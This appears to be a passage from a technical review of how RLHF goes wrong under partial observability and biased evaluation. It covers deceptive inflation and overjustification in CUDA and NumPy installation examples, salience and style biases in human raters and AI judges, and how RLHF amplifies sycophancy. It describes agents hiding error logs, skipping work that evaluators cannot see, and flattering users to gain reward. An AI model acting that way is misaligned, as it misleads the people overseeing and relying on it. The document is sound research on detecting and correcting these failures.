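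This time a log that doesn't mention NumPy may be good news. If the evaluator believes with probability *p<sub>D</sub>* that it means a quiet success, the agent can skip NumPy and still appear to have earned 5*p<sub>D</sub>*. If NumPy installs successfully with probability *p*, a verbose installation earns *p*(5 − *r*) − (1 − *p*) on average, and the evaluator sees exactly that. Skipping NumPy looks better than a verbose installation when

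$$p_D>\frac{p(6-r)-1}{5}$$

With *p* at 0.5 and *r* at 1, the threshold is 0.3.

| Policy after installing Python | True return | Apparent return, *p<sub>D</sub>* = 0.9 | Apparent return, *p<sub>D</sub>* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent skips the work if the evaluator is trusting and produces needless logs if the evaluator is sceptical. It never learns to install NumPy quietly, whatever the evaluator believes, because the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from skipping the installation, and a failure looks worse than skipping it.

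When the evaluator is trusting, skipping NumPy is deceptive inflation, with an overestimation error of 4.5. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because its underestimation error is zero, while the quiet installation's is 0.25. The name fits badly because the agent has not justified anything, but the definition covers any policy that evaluators underestimate less and that performs worse, whatever the reason.

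Lang and colleagues trained agents with simulated evaluators at many levels of belief and many values of *r*. In the CUDA task, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy task, the agent's behaviour matched the formula in all but four cases, where it used verbose logs when the theory predicted it would skip the installation.

### Why at least one of the errors must occur

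Their main theorem applies when the same run always gives the evaluator the same observation. If standard RLHF produces a policy π that is not truly the best, and a truly best policy π\* does not maximise the apparent return, then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π\*.

The proof begins with a single run. The evaluator cannot both overestimate and underestimate it, so at least one of the two errors is zero, and

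$$E^+(h)-E^-(h)=G_{\text{obs}}(h)-G(h)$$

Averaging over the runs of a policy gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

The trained policy looks better than π\* but is worse. Its apparent return therefore exceeds its true return by more than is the case for π\*:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*)$$

Replacing each side with the corresponding errors and rearranging gives

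$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\pi)\big]>0$$

At least one of the brackets must be positive. If the left bracket is positive, evaluators overestimate π more than π\*, and since π also looks better, this is deceptive inflation. If the right bracket is positive, they underestimate π less than π\*, and since π is also worse, this is overjustification.

The argument is little more than bookkeeping, but that makes it very general, because it holds for any belief the evaluator might have. It also limits the damage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate it as a bound:

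$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big]-\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*)\big]$$

An agent cannot lose more true return than the extra error in its favour. For example, when the agent hid its CUDA errors, the extra error was 1.5 and it lost 0.5 in true return.

An agent can be good or bad whether its evaluator overestimates or underestimates it, though. Suppose an agent has four possible actions that produce only two different logs. One log could come from an action worth 10 or an action worth −100, and the other from an action worth 5 or an action worth 4. An evaluator who thinks the four actions are equally likely rates the logs at −45 and 4.5. If the action worth 4 also carries a small risk of the disastrous result, the agent learns to take the action worth 5. The evaluator slightly underestimates that action, but the agent could have taken one worth 10.

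### Correcting for a known belief

Developers who knew the evaluator's belief could take it into account. Instead of fitting a reward directly to the choices, they would look for one whose apparent returns explain them. But several different rewards might do so equally well. The ambiguity theorem identifies them all. A return function *G̃* fits the choices exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf B\,\cap\,\operatorname{im}\mathbf\Gamma$$

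where *c* is a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The set ker **B** contains every change in the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator sees. The set im **Γ** contains the return functions that come from giving each state a fixed reward and adding up the rewards over a run. A change that belongs to both sets can alter what the agent should do without altering any of the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the best policy.

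The CUDA task has a dangerous ambiguity, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator sees this log and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent suppressed errors. Adding 90 to the reward for success with suppressed errors and subtracting 10 from the reward for success without them leaves the average reward for the log unchanged, since 0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 is zero. The evaluator's comparisons therefore cannot rule out the altered reward, yet an agent trained on it would suppress errors.

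The NumPy task is unambiguous because the evaluator can see when NumPy fails after Python is installed, when it fails because the agent never installed Python, and when the agent does nothing. The difference between the two failures gives the value of Python alone. If *p<sub>D</sub>* is 0.9, a log that doesn't mention NumPy appears to be worth 4.5 more than Python alone. Dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives 5, the true value of a quiet success.

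Lang and colleagues tested this belief-aware learning in four cases, with *r* at 1 and the simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities as data.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief when the log is silent | Best policy | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | Hidden failure: 0.5 | Log errors | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | Hidden failure: 0.9 | Stop | Logs errors | Stops |
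| NumPy, 0.5 | Quiet success: 0.9 | Install quietly | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Quiet success: 0.1 | Install quietly | Uses verbose logs | Installs quietly |

Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. But Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the CUDA task to luck, because the ambiguity remained. Only the NumPy results follow from the theory, and they relied on a simulated evaluator whose belief the algorithm knew exactly.

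When ambiguity remains, correcting for the evaluator's belief can make things worse. Suppose actions A and B look the same to the evaluator and are each worth 1, while C looks different and is worth 2. Standard RLHF correctly chooses C. If the evaluator thinks A and B are equally likely, a belief-aware algorithm could settle on values of 101 for A and −99 for B, which fit the evaluator's choices just as well because they also average 1. The agent would then choose A.

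Small mistakes about the evaluator's belief are less of a problem. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. In the NumPy task, developers who assumed a belief of 0.8 when it was really 0.9 would infer a value of 5.6 for a quiet success instead of 5, and the agent would still install NumPy quietly. With a large mistake, such as assuming 0.9 when the belief was really 0.1, they would infer a value of only 0.56, and the agent would go back to verbose logs.

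### Beliefs about features

Nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it, and no developer could write down all those probabilities. Lang and Forré suppose instead that people think about features, such as whether code is valid or simple. The true return is then a weighted sum like the one that defines the true objective, and the evaluator's feedback uses the same value weights but the features that the evaluator believes are present:

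$$G(h)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i(h)\qquad\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_i w_i\,\hat x_i(o)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>*(*h*) is how much of feature *i* the run really contains, and *x̂<sub>i</sub>*(*o*) is how much the evaluator thinks it contains. A human belief model consists of the list of features, these two functions, and any known restrictions on the weights. The task is to infer the weights from the feedback. Lang and Forré simplify the task by assuming that evaluators give numerical scores instead of comparisons.

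In one example, a child scores four stories. A story that breaks rules and has a moral scores −3, and one with a moral and a non-linear plot scores 1. A scary story with a moral scores 0, and a story with three units of non-linear plot and two of moral scores 4. Only one set of weights fits these scores: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for a non-linear plot, 1 for scariness and −1 for a moral. The developer can use these weights to predict how much the child would like any other story that varies in the same four features.

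The method can work even if the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose an evaluator awards 2 points for valid code and deducts 5 for a security vulnerability, but overlooks the vulnerability in one valid program and gives it 2. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, the developer can't infer the deduction from the scores, and a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits them equally well. Adding one valid program with an obvious vulnerability solves this, because the developer can infer the deduction of 5 from its score of −3. The misjudged program does no harm as long as the developer knows that the evaluator missed its vulnerability.

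Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true return. One way to guarantee this is to show the evaluator enough examples that any real combination of features is a weighted sum of the combinations the evaluator perceived, with negative weights allowed.

A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré prove that a different model will do if it covers the true one. Let the developer's model have features *y<sub>j</sub>*, and let *ŷ<sub>j</sub>* be its account of what the evaluator perceives. It covers the true model if, for any weights *w* that the evaluator might have, there are weights *u* that give the same returns and the same feedback:

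$$\sum_j u_j\,y_j(h)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i(h)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j u_j\,\hat y_j(o)=\sum_i w_i\,\hat x_i(o)$$

for every run *h* and every observation *o*. If the developer's model is also complete, fitting it to the feedback recovers the true return, even though its features are different from the evaluator's.

A longer list of features makes it easier to cover the evaluator's model but can add ambiguity. In another of the paper's examples, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid to press a button. The evaluator sees the grid from one side and cares only about where the hand is relative to the button. A model with a separate feature for each of the 16 arrangements of hand and button covers this evaluator's model. But two arrangements that are mirror images can look identical from the side, so adding 1 to the reward for one and subtracting 1 from the reward for the other leaves the feedback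 unchanged. The ambiguity disappears if the developer requires mirror images to have equal rewards.

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, though they report no experiments. Interpretability researchers have used linear functions to translate such representations into human concepts, and a linear translation is enough for covering if it also matches the evaluator's beliefs. The suggestion partly answers a later objection to earlier belief models. Li and colleagues objected that people have to specify the beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended agent tasks. But the developer would still need to predict what evaluators overlook, and a model that detects every vulnerability in a program may poorly predict what a hurried reviewer would notice.

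### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem requires the same run to produce the same observation every time, although different runs may look alike. Without that assumption, standard RLHF no longer learns exactly the apparent return. Suppose action A is worth −1 and action B is worth 2, and an evaluator who considers them equally likely sees a signal that identifies the action correctly two times out of three. The evaluator expects a return of 0 after seeing the signal for A and 1 after seeing the signal for B. Averaged over the possible signals, the apparent returns of the actions differ by 0.33. But the evaluator would prefer B about 58 per cent of the time, from which standard RLHF infers a difference of 0.31, still in B's favour. The proof's accounting of errors doesn't depend on the assumption, so any policy that has a higher apparent return than π\* and is worse must still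 show one of the two errors. Developers who know the evaluator's belief and how often the signal is wrong can recover the full difference of 3.

The model also assumes that evaluators work out the average return under their beliefs and choose accordingly, with some randomness. People don't do this, but Lang and colleagues describe the assumption as optimistic and show that in some tasks no other way of choosing would help. Suppose an agent can skip a repair (worth 0), do a sloppy one (worth 1), or do a careful one (worth 10). One careful attempt in ten fails and leaves things as if the agent had done nothing, but a careful attempt is still worth 9 on average. The evaluator cannot tell a finished sloppy repair from a finished careful one, so it must give both the same score. If that score is higher than the score for no repair, the agent does sloppy repairs, because they never fail. If it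 is lower, the agent does nothing.

The model doesn't cover an agent that manages someone's savings and falsely tells the owner that they are growing, because what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not on the agent's reports. Language models often describe their own work, and experiments have found that training can make them better at misleading people. *RLHS* (2025) studies another problem outside the model, in which evaluators mispredict what will happen after an interaction ends.

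Finally, the evaluator's belief stays the same while the agent changes. Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew both the agent's exact policy and how the environment works would judge the policy correctly on average. Such an evaluator could work out the average return without seeing anything. They consider such an evaluator unrealistic, and even with one, an agent that learns from scores for individual runs would not necessarily reach the best policy.

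When installation in the CUDA task has a one-in-ten chance of success, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. An evaluator who knows the agent always does this sets *p<sub>H</sub>* to 0 and correctly values the policy at 1. But if the agent then tries the installation and hides any errors, its failures look like stopping, and its average apparent return is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1, or 2. Training therefore moves the agent away from stopping. If the evaluator realizes this and raises *p<sub>H</sub>* to 1, the agent switches to logging its errors, for an average return of −2.5. It keeps attempting the installation, which usually fails, because stopping now looks like a hidden failure and appears to be worth −5.

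## Do evaluators overweight what is easy to notice?

An evaluator who can see all of an agent's work may still judge it badly by paying more attention to some parts than others. Salient features draw attention automatically. People quickly find a red T among blue Ls, however many Ls there are, but a red object among green ones makes it harder for them to find other things. *Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) reviews an economic theory based on such findings. An attribute stands out if it contrasts with the alternatives, differs from what people remember, or is prominently displayed. Buyers then give it too much weight and neglect the rest. For example, the design of an expensive handbag can distract a shopper from its price.

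### How attention changes a choice

The theory multiplies each value weight *w<sub>i</sub>* by an attention factor *a<sub>i</sub>*, which is larger the more attribute *i* stands out:

$$\hat V=\sum_i a_i\,w_i\,x_i$$

One measure of how much an attribute stands out is its distance from the average of the options, in proportion to its size:

$$S_i=\frac{|x_i-\bar x_i|}{x_i+\bar x_i}$$

Suppose that an evaluator compares two answers, and that presentation and accuracy each have a value weight of 1. In one version of the theory, the most salient attribute keeps its full weight and the next counts only δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1. (The theory also rescales the weights, but here that affects both answers equally.)

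| Answer | Presentation | Accuracy | True value | Evaluator's value if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 15 | 8.5 |

The answers differ by more points in accuracy than in presentation, but the proportional difference in accuracy is smaller. Presentation is therefore more salient than accuracy for both answers, at 0.20 against 0.14 for answer A and 0.33 against 0.11 for answer B. The evaluator picks the worse answer whenever δ is below 0.8.

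If the two answers were equally well presented, presentation would not be salient. The weight an evaluator gives to each quality can therefore change from one pair of answers to the next. A standard reward model cannot represent this because it scores each answer on its own.

Economists disagree about which differences attract attention. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's theory, people overweight the attribute that varies most among the options. Here that would be accuracy, so the evaluator would choose correctly. Bushong and colleagues argue that a wide range instead makes each point seem smaller. Bordalo and colleagues cite evidence for both effects.

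In the theory, an attribute that nobody displays comes to mind only some of the time, and when it does, people fill in the value they remember from similar cases. An evaluator who cannot see whether an answer is accurate may therefore give it credit for the assistant's usual accuracy. Two answers from the same assistant would then get the same credit for accuracy, even if one contained an invented figure.

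### Noticeable, measurable and valuable

An outcome can be easy to notice without being easy to measure, and neither makes it valuable.

| Feature of an answer | Noticeable | Measurable | Valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Immediately | Fairly well, from people's ratings | If it reflects how reliable the answer is |
| Length | Roughly | Exactly, by counting words | If the extra text is useful |
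| Factual accuracy | Often not | Yes, but checking takes time | Almost always |

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a model's assertive tone matches its certainty. They asked 467 people in the United States to rate how assertive a model's explanations sounded, and trained another model to predict such ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the ratings, so assertiveness is reasonably measurable. But on a set of fact-checked political claims, assertiveness had a correlation of only 0.3 with the model's certainty, which they estimated by asking the model how uncertain it was and adjusting the replies. In the survey the correlation was close to zero, but the researchers had deliberately made some of those explanations more or less assertive, which would weaken any link.

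A confident tone is a weak sign of accuracy. Length is different because a program can count words perfectly, but the count doesn't show whether the reader needed them.

### Errors that raters miss in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran an early test of what a single quality score captures. They collected 900 outputs (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most written by four models and the rest by people. One group of paid raters marked each output for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

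The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Making factual errors or misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but these errors were very rare.

A heavy penalty for refusals may be right, since a refusal leaves the user with nothing. The low weight on factual errors is harder to interpret. Raters agreed much less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Random mistakes in marking errors shrink their estimated effect on quality, so part of the difference in weights may come from poor measurement. The second group may also have noticed some factual errors and not minded them.

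A second experiment, with 1,500 outputs, tested whether tone affects what people notice. The models were given hidden instructions to answer assertively, cautiously, in complex language or in simple language. Hosking and colleagues also checked a sample of about 60 answers for each instruction themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by paid raters | Factual errors found by the researchers |
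|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The paid raters found errors least often in the assertive answers and most often in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The researchers' rates are only estimates, because their samples were small and they knew what they were testing. But for the assertive answers, the paid raters marked about one erroneous answer for every eleven the researchers found, and for the cautious answers, they marked more than one for every two.

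Rated quality also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Hosking and colleagues caution that the first correlation doesn't establish whether assertiveness raises ratings, because good answers may simply sound more assertive. The hidden instructions only partly settle this. Cautious answers received the lowest ratings, but they also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so raters may have disliked more than their tone.

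### Changing one feature at a time

Length, tone and content usually vary together, so researchers need pairs of answers that differ in as few ways as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* creates such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrites an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrites the result to remove it again. The paper compares these two rewritten versions so that any traces of rewriting appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority preference served as the human standard.

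The researchers tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The reward models' training data may be part of the explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used list formatting, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model can turn a slight preference like the second into a consistent one. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models but −0.12 for people judging the same pairs.

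To correct this, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the answer people had rejected, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. After further training on these pairs, the average gap between how often the models and people chose the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with almost no change on a general test of reward models. The models' disagreement with people fell less, from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent of pairs.

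These measures can diverge because two evaluators can choose the longer answer equally often but on different questions. The new examples teach a model to penalise a feature, but they don't teach it when the feature is useful. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. Before this training, the reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so the training overcorrected.

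### Biases of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, so these preferences matter for rewards as well as tests. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five such models on pairs of answers that should have been judged a tie. In one set, the two answers had the same content but only one used markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold text. In another, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other without adding anything. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share on which it chose the other.

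| Judge | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges preferred it at least 88 per cent of the time, but three of them also rewarded padding.

Stronger models tend to be less biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that susceptibility to 12 biases averages 35.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But progress has been uneven. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two older ones. They altered one thing about a pair of answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they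 repeated the question unaltered.

Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older ones. The older judges rewarded padding, but the newer ones penalized it enough to reject the better answer when the researchers padded it, although they had instructions to ignore length. The newer judges reacted to an emotional tone or an added citation as much as the older ones did.

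A judge can overweight a feature by disliking it too, as when it marks down every long answer. This bias is easy to miss because many tests add the padding or citation only to the worse answer, where a judge that dislikes it looks accurate. Lukassen and colleagues found a clear case among typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Adding a citation to the worse answer raised a typical model's accuracy from 66 to 81 per cent, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41 per cent.

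Some of these reactions may be sensible. The citations were invented, and one attributed a comment about the last step in a young bird's development to Nelson Mandela. Padding can also make a clear answer worse than its rival, and the judge should then change its verdict. The emotional rewrites may also have changed how clear the answers were. Nobody has yet compared the judges' verdicts with people's on the same items.

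A feature can distort a reward without changing the evaluator's choice. For several of these changes, on 19 to 24 per cent of prompts, a typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its choice stayed the same. If developers used that probability as a reward, an agent could still gain from the feature.

### Do expertise, time and separate ratings help?

Practice can reduce distraction. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of an experienced driver who stays focused on the road when someone suddenly appears on the pavement. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the researchers found more errors than the paid raters did, which suggests that more careful checking helps. The raters had instructions to look facts up, but they earned only 60 pence for checking a pair of answers. The researchers probably differed from them in knowledge, time and motivation, so the comparison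 can't separate the effects of these.

Experts also often disagree with one another. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, mostly in computer science, to rank long research reports written by AI systems. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes on average. Two experts comparing the same pair of reports agreed only 55 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent if a tie counts as half agreeing with a preference for one report.

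In further rounds, the experts also rated each report's coverage, relevance and citations separately, which raised the average time to 90 minutes. One round used questions near the experts' own fields, and another used questions they had written themselves on subjects they knew very well. The table shows how often an automated judge's score for one quality matched the experts' overall preference and how often it matched their rating of that same quality.

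| Quality and expertise | Match with overall preference | Match with separate rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, near the expert's field | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Coverage, expert's own question | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance, near the expert's field | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Relevance, expert's own question | 22.7% | 54.7% |

We therefore learn little about any one quality from an overall preference, and more from separate ratings. Deeper expertise raised agreement on relevance but hardly affected agreement on coverage. When the experts reviewed their disagreements with the automated judge about relevance, they accepted its judgment more often on questions outside the areas they knew best. The study did not test whether any of this makes experts less susceptible to style. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports in the same format beforehand, which removes one noticeable difference without relying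 on the evaluator to ignore it.

Asking raters to score each quality separately does not fully prevent their impression of one quality from affecting their score for another. Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong question as an attention check. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though an irrelevant answer can be accurate. A checklist can also change what raters value. When raters had checked for specific errors, their overall scores tracked those errors more closely than did the scores of raters who had seen no list. This helps if the list covers what matters, but raters may pay even less attention to anything it omits.

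Results for AI judges are mixed. Soumik combined a five-part rubric with step-by-step analysis and collected each verdict twice, once with the answers in each order. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this overall gain doesn't show that the bias toward markdown disappeared. When Lukassen and colleagues asked eight typed decision models about six criteria separately and averaged the results, average bias rose slightly for six models, stayed the same for one and fell for one.

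### When a liking for style is a real preference

People may prefer well-presented answers because presentation helps them. Lists can make instructions easier to follow, and enjoying a lively explanation is itself a benefit. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had polished, especially for clarity and excitement, but were divided on which versions seemed more trustworthy. If readers value clarity for itself, it has a positive value weight, and a reward that ignored it would be wrong.

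This defence works less well for confident tone. Tone can raise an evaluator's score in two ways, because the evaluator may enjoy it or may overestimate the accuracy *x* of a confident answer:

$$\hat V=w_{\text{tone}}\,x_{\text{tone}}+w_{\text{accuracy}}\,\hat x_{\text{accuracy}}(x_{\text{tone}})$$

The first term can express a real preference, but the second contains a factual mistake if a more confident tone makes an answer seem more accurate without changing its actual accuracy. The raters who overlooked errors in assertive answers made this kind of mistake, and presumably would not have wanted to.

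An AI judge has an even weaker claim, since its job is to stand in for readers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which AI judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. Soumik showed 30 of the markdown pairs to two people, who preferred markdown 57 per cent of the time on average. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Soumik concludes that markdown did not really make the text more readable. But even if the 60 human judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so people could have had a modest preference for markdown. The results are better evidence that most of the AI judges exaggerated any preference people had.

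People's real preferences also differ. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, one expert's overall rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another expert put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims. A reward fitted to their pooled choices could give each quality a weight that neither expert would choose.

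## Does training overweight salient outcomes beyond what the reward says?

If evaluators reward confident answers, an agent that learns to sound confident may only be doing what its reward encourages. It has a salience bias of its own only if confidence counts for more in its choices than in the reward. For a salient dimension *s* and a less noticeable dimension *p*, the size of this extra bias is

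$$\text{excess}=\log\frac{b_s}{b_p}-\log\frac{r_s}{r_p}$$

Suppose presentation and accuracy are equally valuable, but the reward gives presentation twice the weight. If the agent also gives it twice the weight, training has added no excess weight. The reward causes the distortion in the agent's behaviour, so correcting the reward should correct the agent. If the agent instead gives presentation six times the weight of accuracy, training has tripled the imbalance, and an agent trained on a balanced reward might still favour presentation.

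The reward weights here are those of the signal used in training, so a reward model's mistakes count as part of the reward. The behavioural weight of a dimension is how much one more point on that dimension raises the log-odds that the agent gives one answer rather than another. A model can have preferences before reward training begins, so the fair comparison is between the reward weights and the change in behavioural weights during training.

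### How quickly a feature grows

Under the KL-penalised objective, the best possible policy for a given prompt has a simple form. Let η be 1/β, which is zero when the penalty is infinitely strong and grows as developers relax it. The best policy is

$$\pi_\eta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta R(y)}}{Z(\eta)},\qquad Z(\eta)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta R(y)}$$

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

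Now let *g*(*y*) be any feature of an answer, such as its length. Its average under this policy is *N*/*Z*, where *N* is the same sum as *Z* with each term multiplied by *g*(*y*). Differentiating with respect to η brings down a factor of *R* in each sum, so *N*′/*Z* is the average of *gR* and *Z*′/*Z* is the average of *R*. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g]=\frac{N'}{Z}-\frac{N}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z'}{Z}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[gR]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[R]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(g,R)$$

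As the penalty relaxes, a feature grows at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, so it grows whenever better-rewarded answers tend to have more of it, even if it isn't explicitly part of the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which answers grew longer under rubric rewards. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2 per cent of the rubric weight, and longer answers met more of them.

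For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance between the feature and the reward is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it, where *p* is the share of answers that have it. If 20 per cent of a model's answers agree with a user's false claim, the rest correct it, and each agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than each correcting one, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08.

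| η | β | Answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no training | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 97% |

In the standard reward model, a gap of 0.5 means that evaluators prefer the agreeing answer only 62 per cent of the time. Going from 62 to 97 per cent looks like exaggeration by the agent. But the log-odds of agreeing have risen by exactly 5, which is η times the reward gap. The same holds for any two answers:

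$$\log\frac{\pi_\eta(y_1)}{\pi_\eta(y_2)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}=\eta\,\big[R(y_1)-R(y_2)\big]$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of outcome dimensions, training adds η*r<sub>i</sub>* to the behavioural weight of dimension *i*. These added weights are proportional to the reward weights, so no dimension gains excess weight. An agent that solved its training problem exactly would have no salience bias of its own, even if its behaviour looked lopsided. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that RLHF "dramatically amplifies a slight length skew" in people's preferences, but that evidence alone doesn't show that agents overweight length relative to the reward.

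### From comparisons to sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the covariance identity to explain why models often become more sycophantic after RLHF. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied. Under weak optimization for the reward, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with the false belief earn more reward on average than answers that correct it.

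When training is stronger, its effect depends on more than the average reward, because the factor *e*<sup>η*R*</sup> favours rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose that correcting answers all earn 0.5, while 95 per cent of agreeing answers earn 0 and the rest earn 5, for an average of 0.25. If agreeing answers start at 20 per cent of all answers, their share falls to 19.7 per cent when η is 0.1 but rises to 56 per cent when η is 1.

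Shapira and colleagues also note that a model which almost never agrees with a false claim can drift only a little, since *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. But this protection is limited, because with the steady reward gap of 0.5, a model that initially agrees 1 per cent of the time reaches 60 per cent when η is 10.

They trace the reward gap to the comparisons the reward model learned from. Only mixed pairs matter, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the reward model fits people's choices exactly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer in these pairs. This average can be negative even when people prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the correction is exceptionally good.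 Agreement wins 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the average reward slightly favours correction.

People favour agreement perhaps because they find the supportive answer kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes are important, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

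The researchers took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer, or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

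They then tested whether this gap predicts how sycophancy changes when answers are selected by reward. In best-of-*N* selection, a model writes *N* answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Increasing *N* made sycophancy more common on prompts where agreement received more reward and less common on the others. This supports the predicted direction, but best-of-*N* does not retrain the model. A model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor, but they did not split that result by the direction of the gap.

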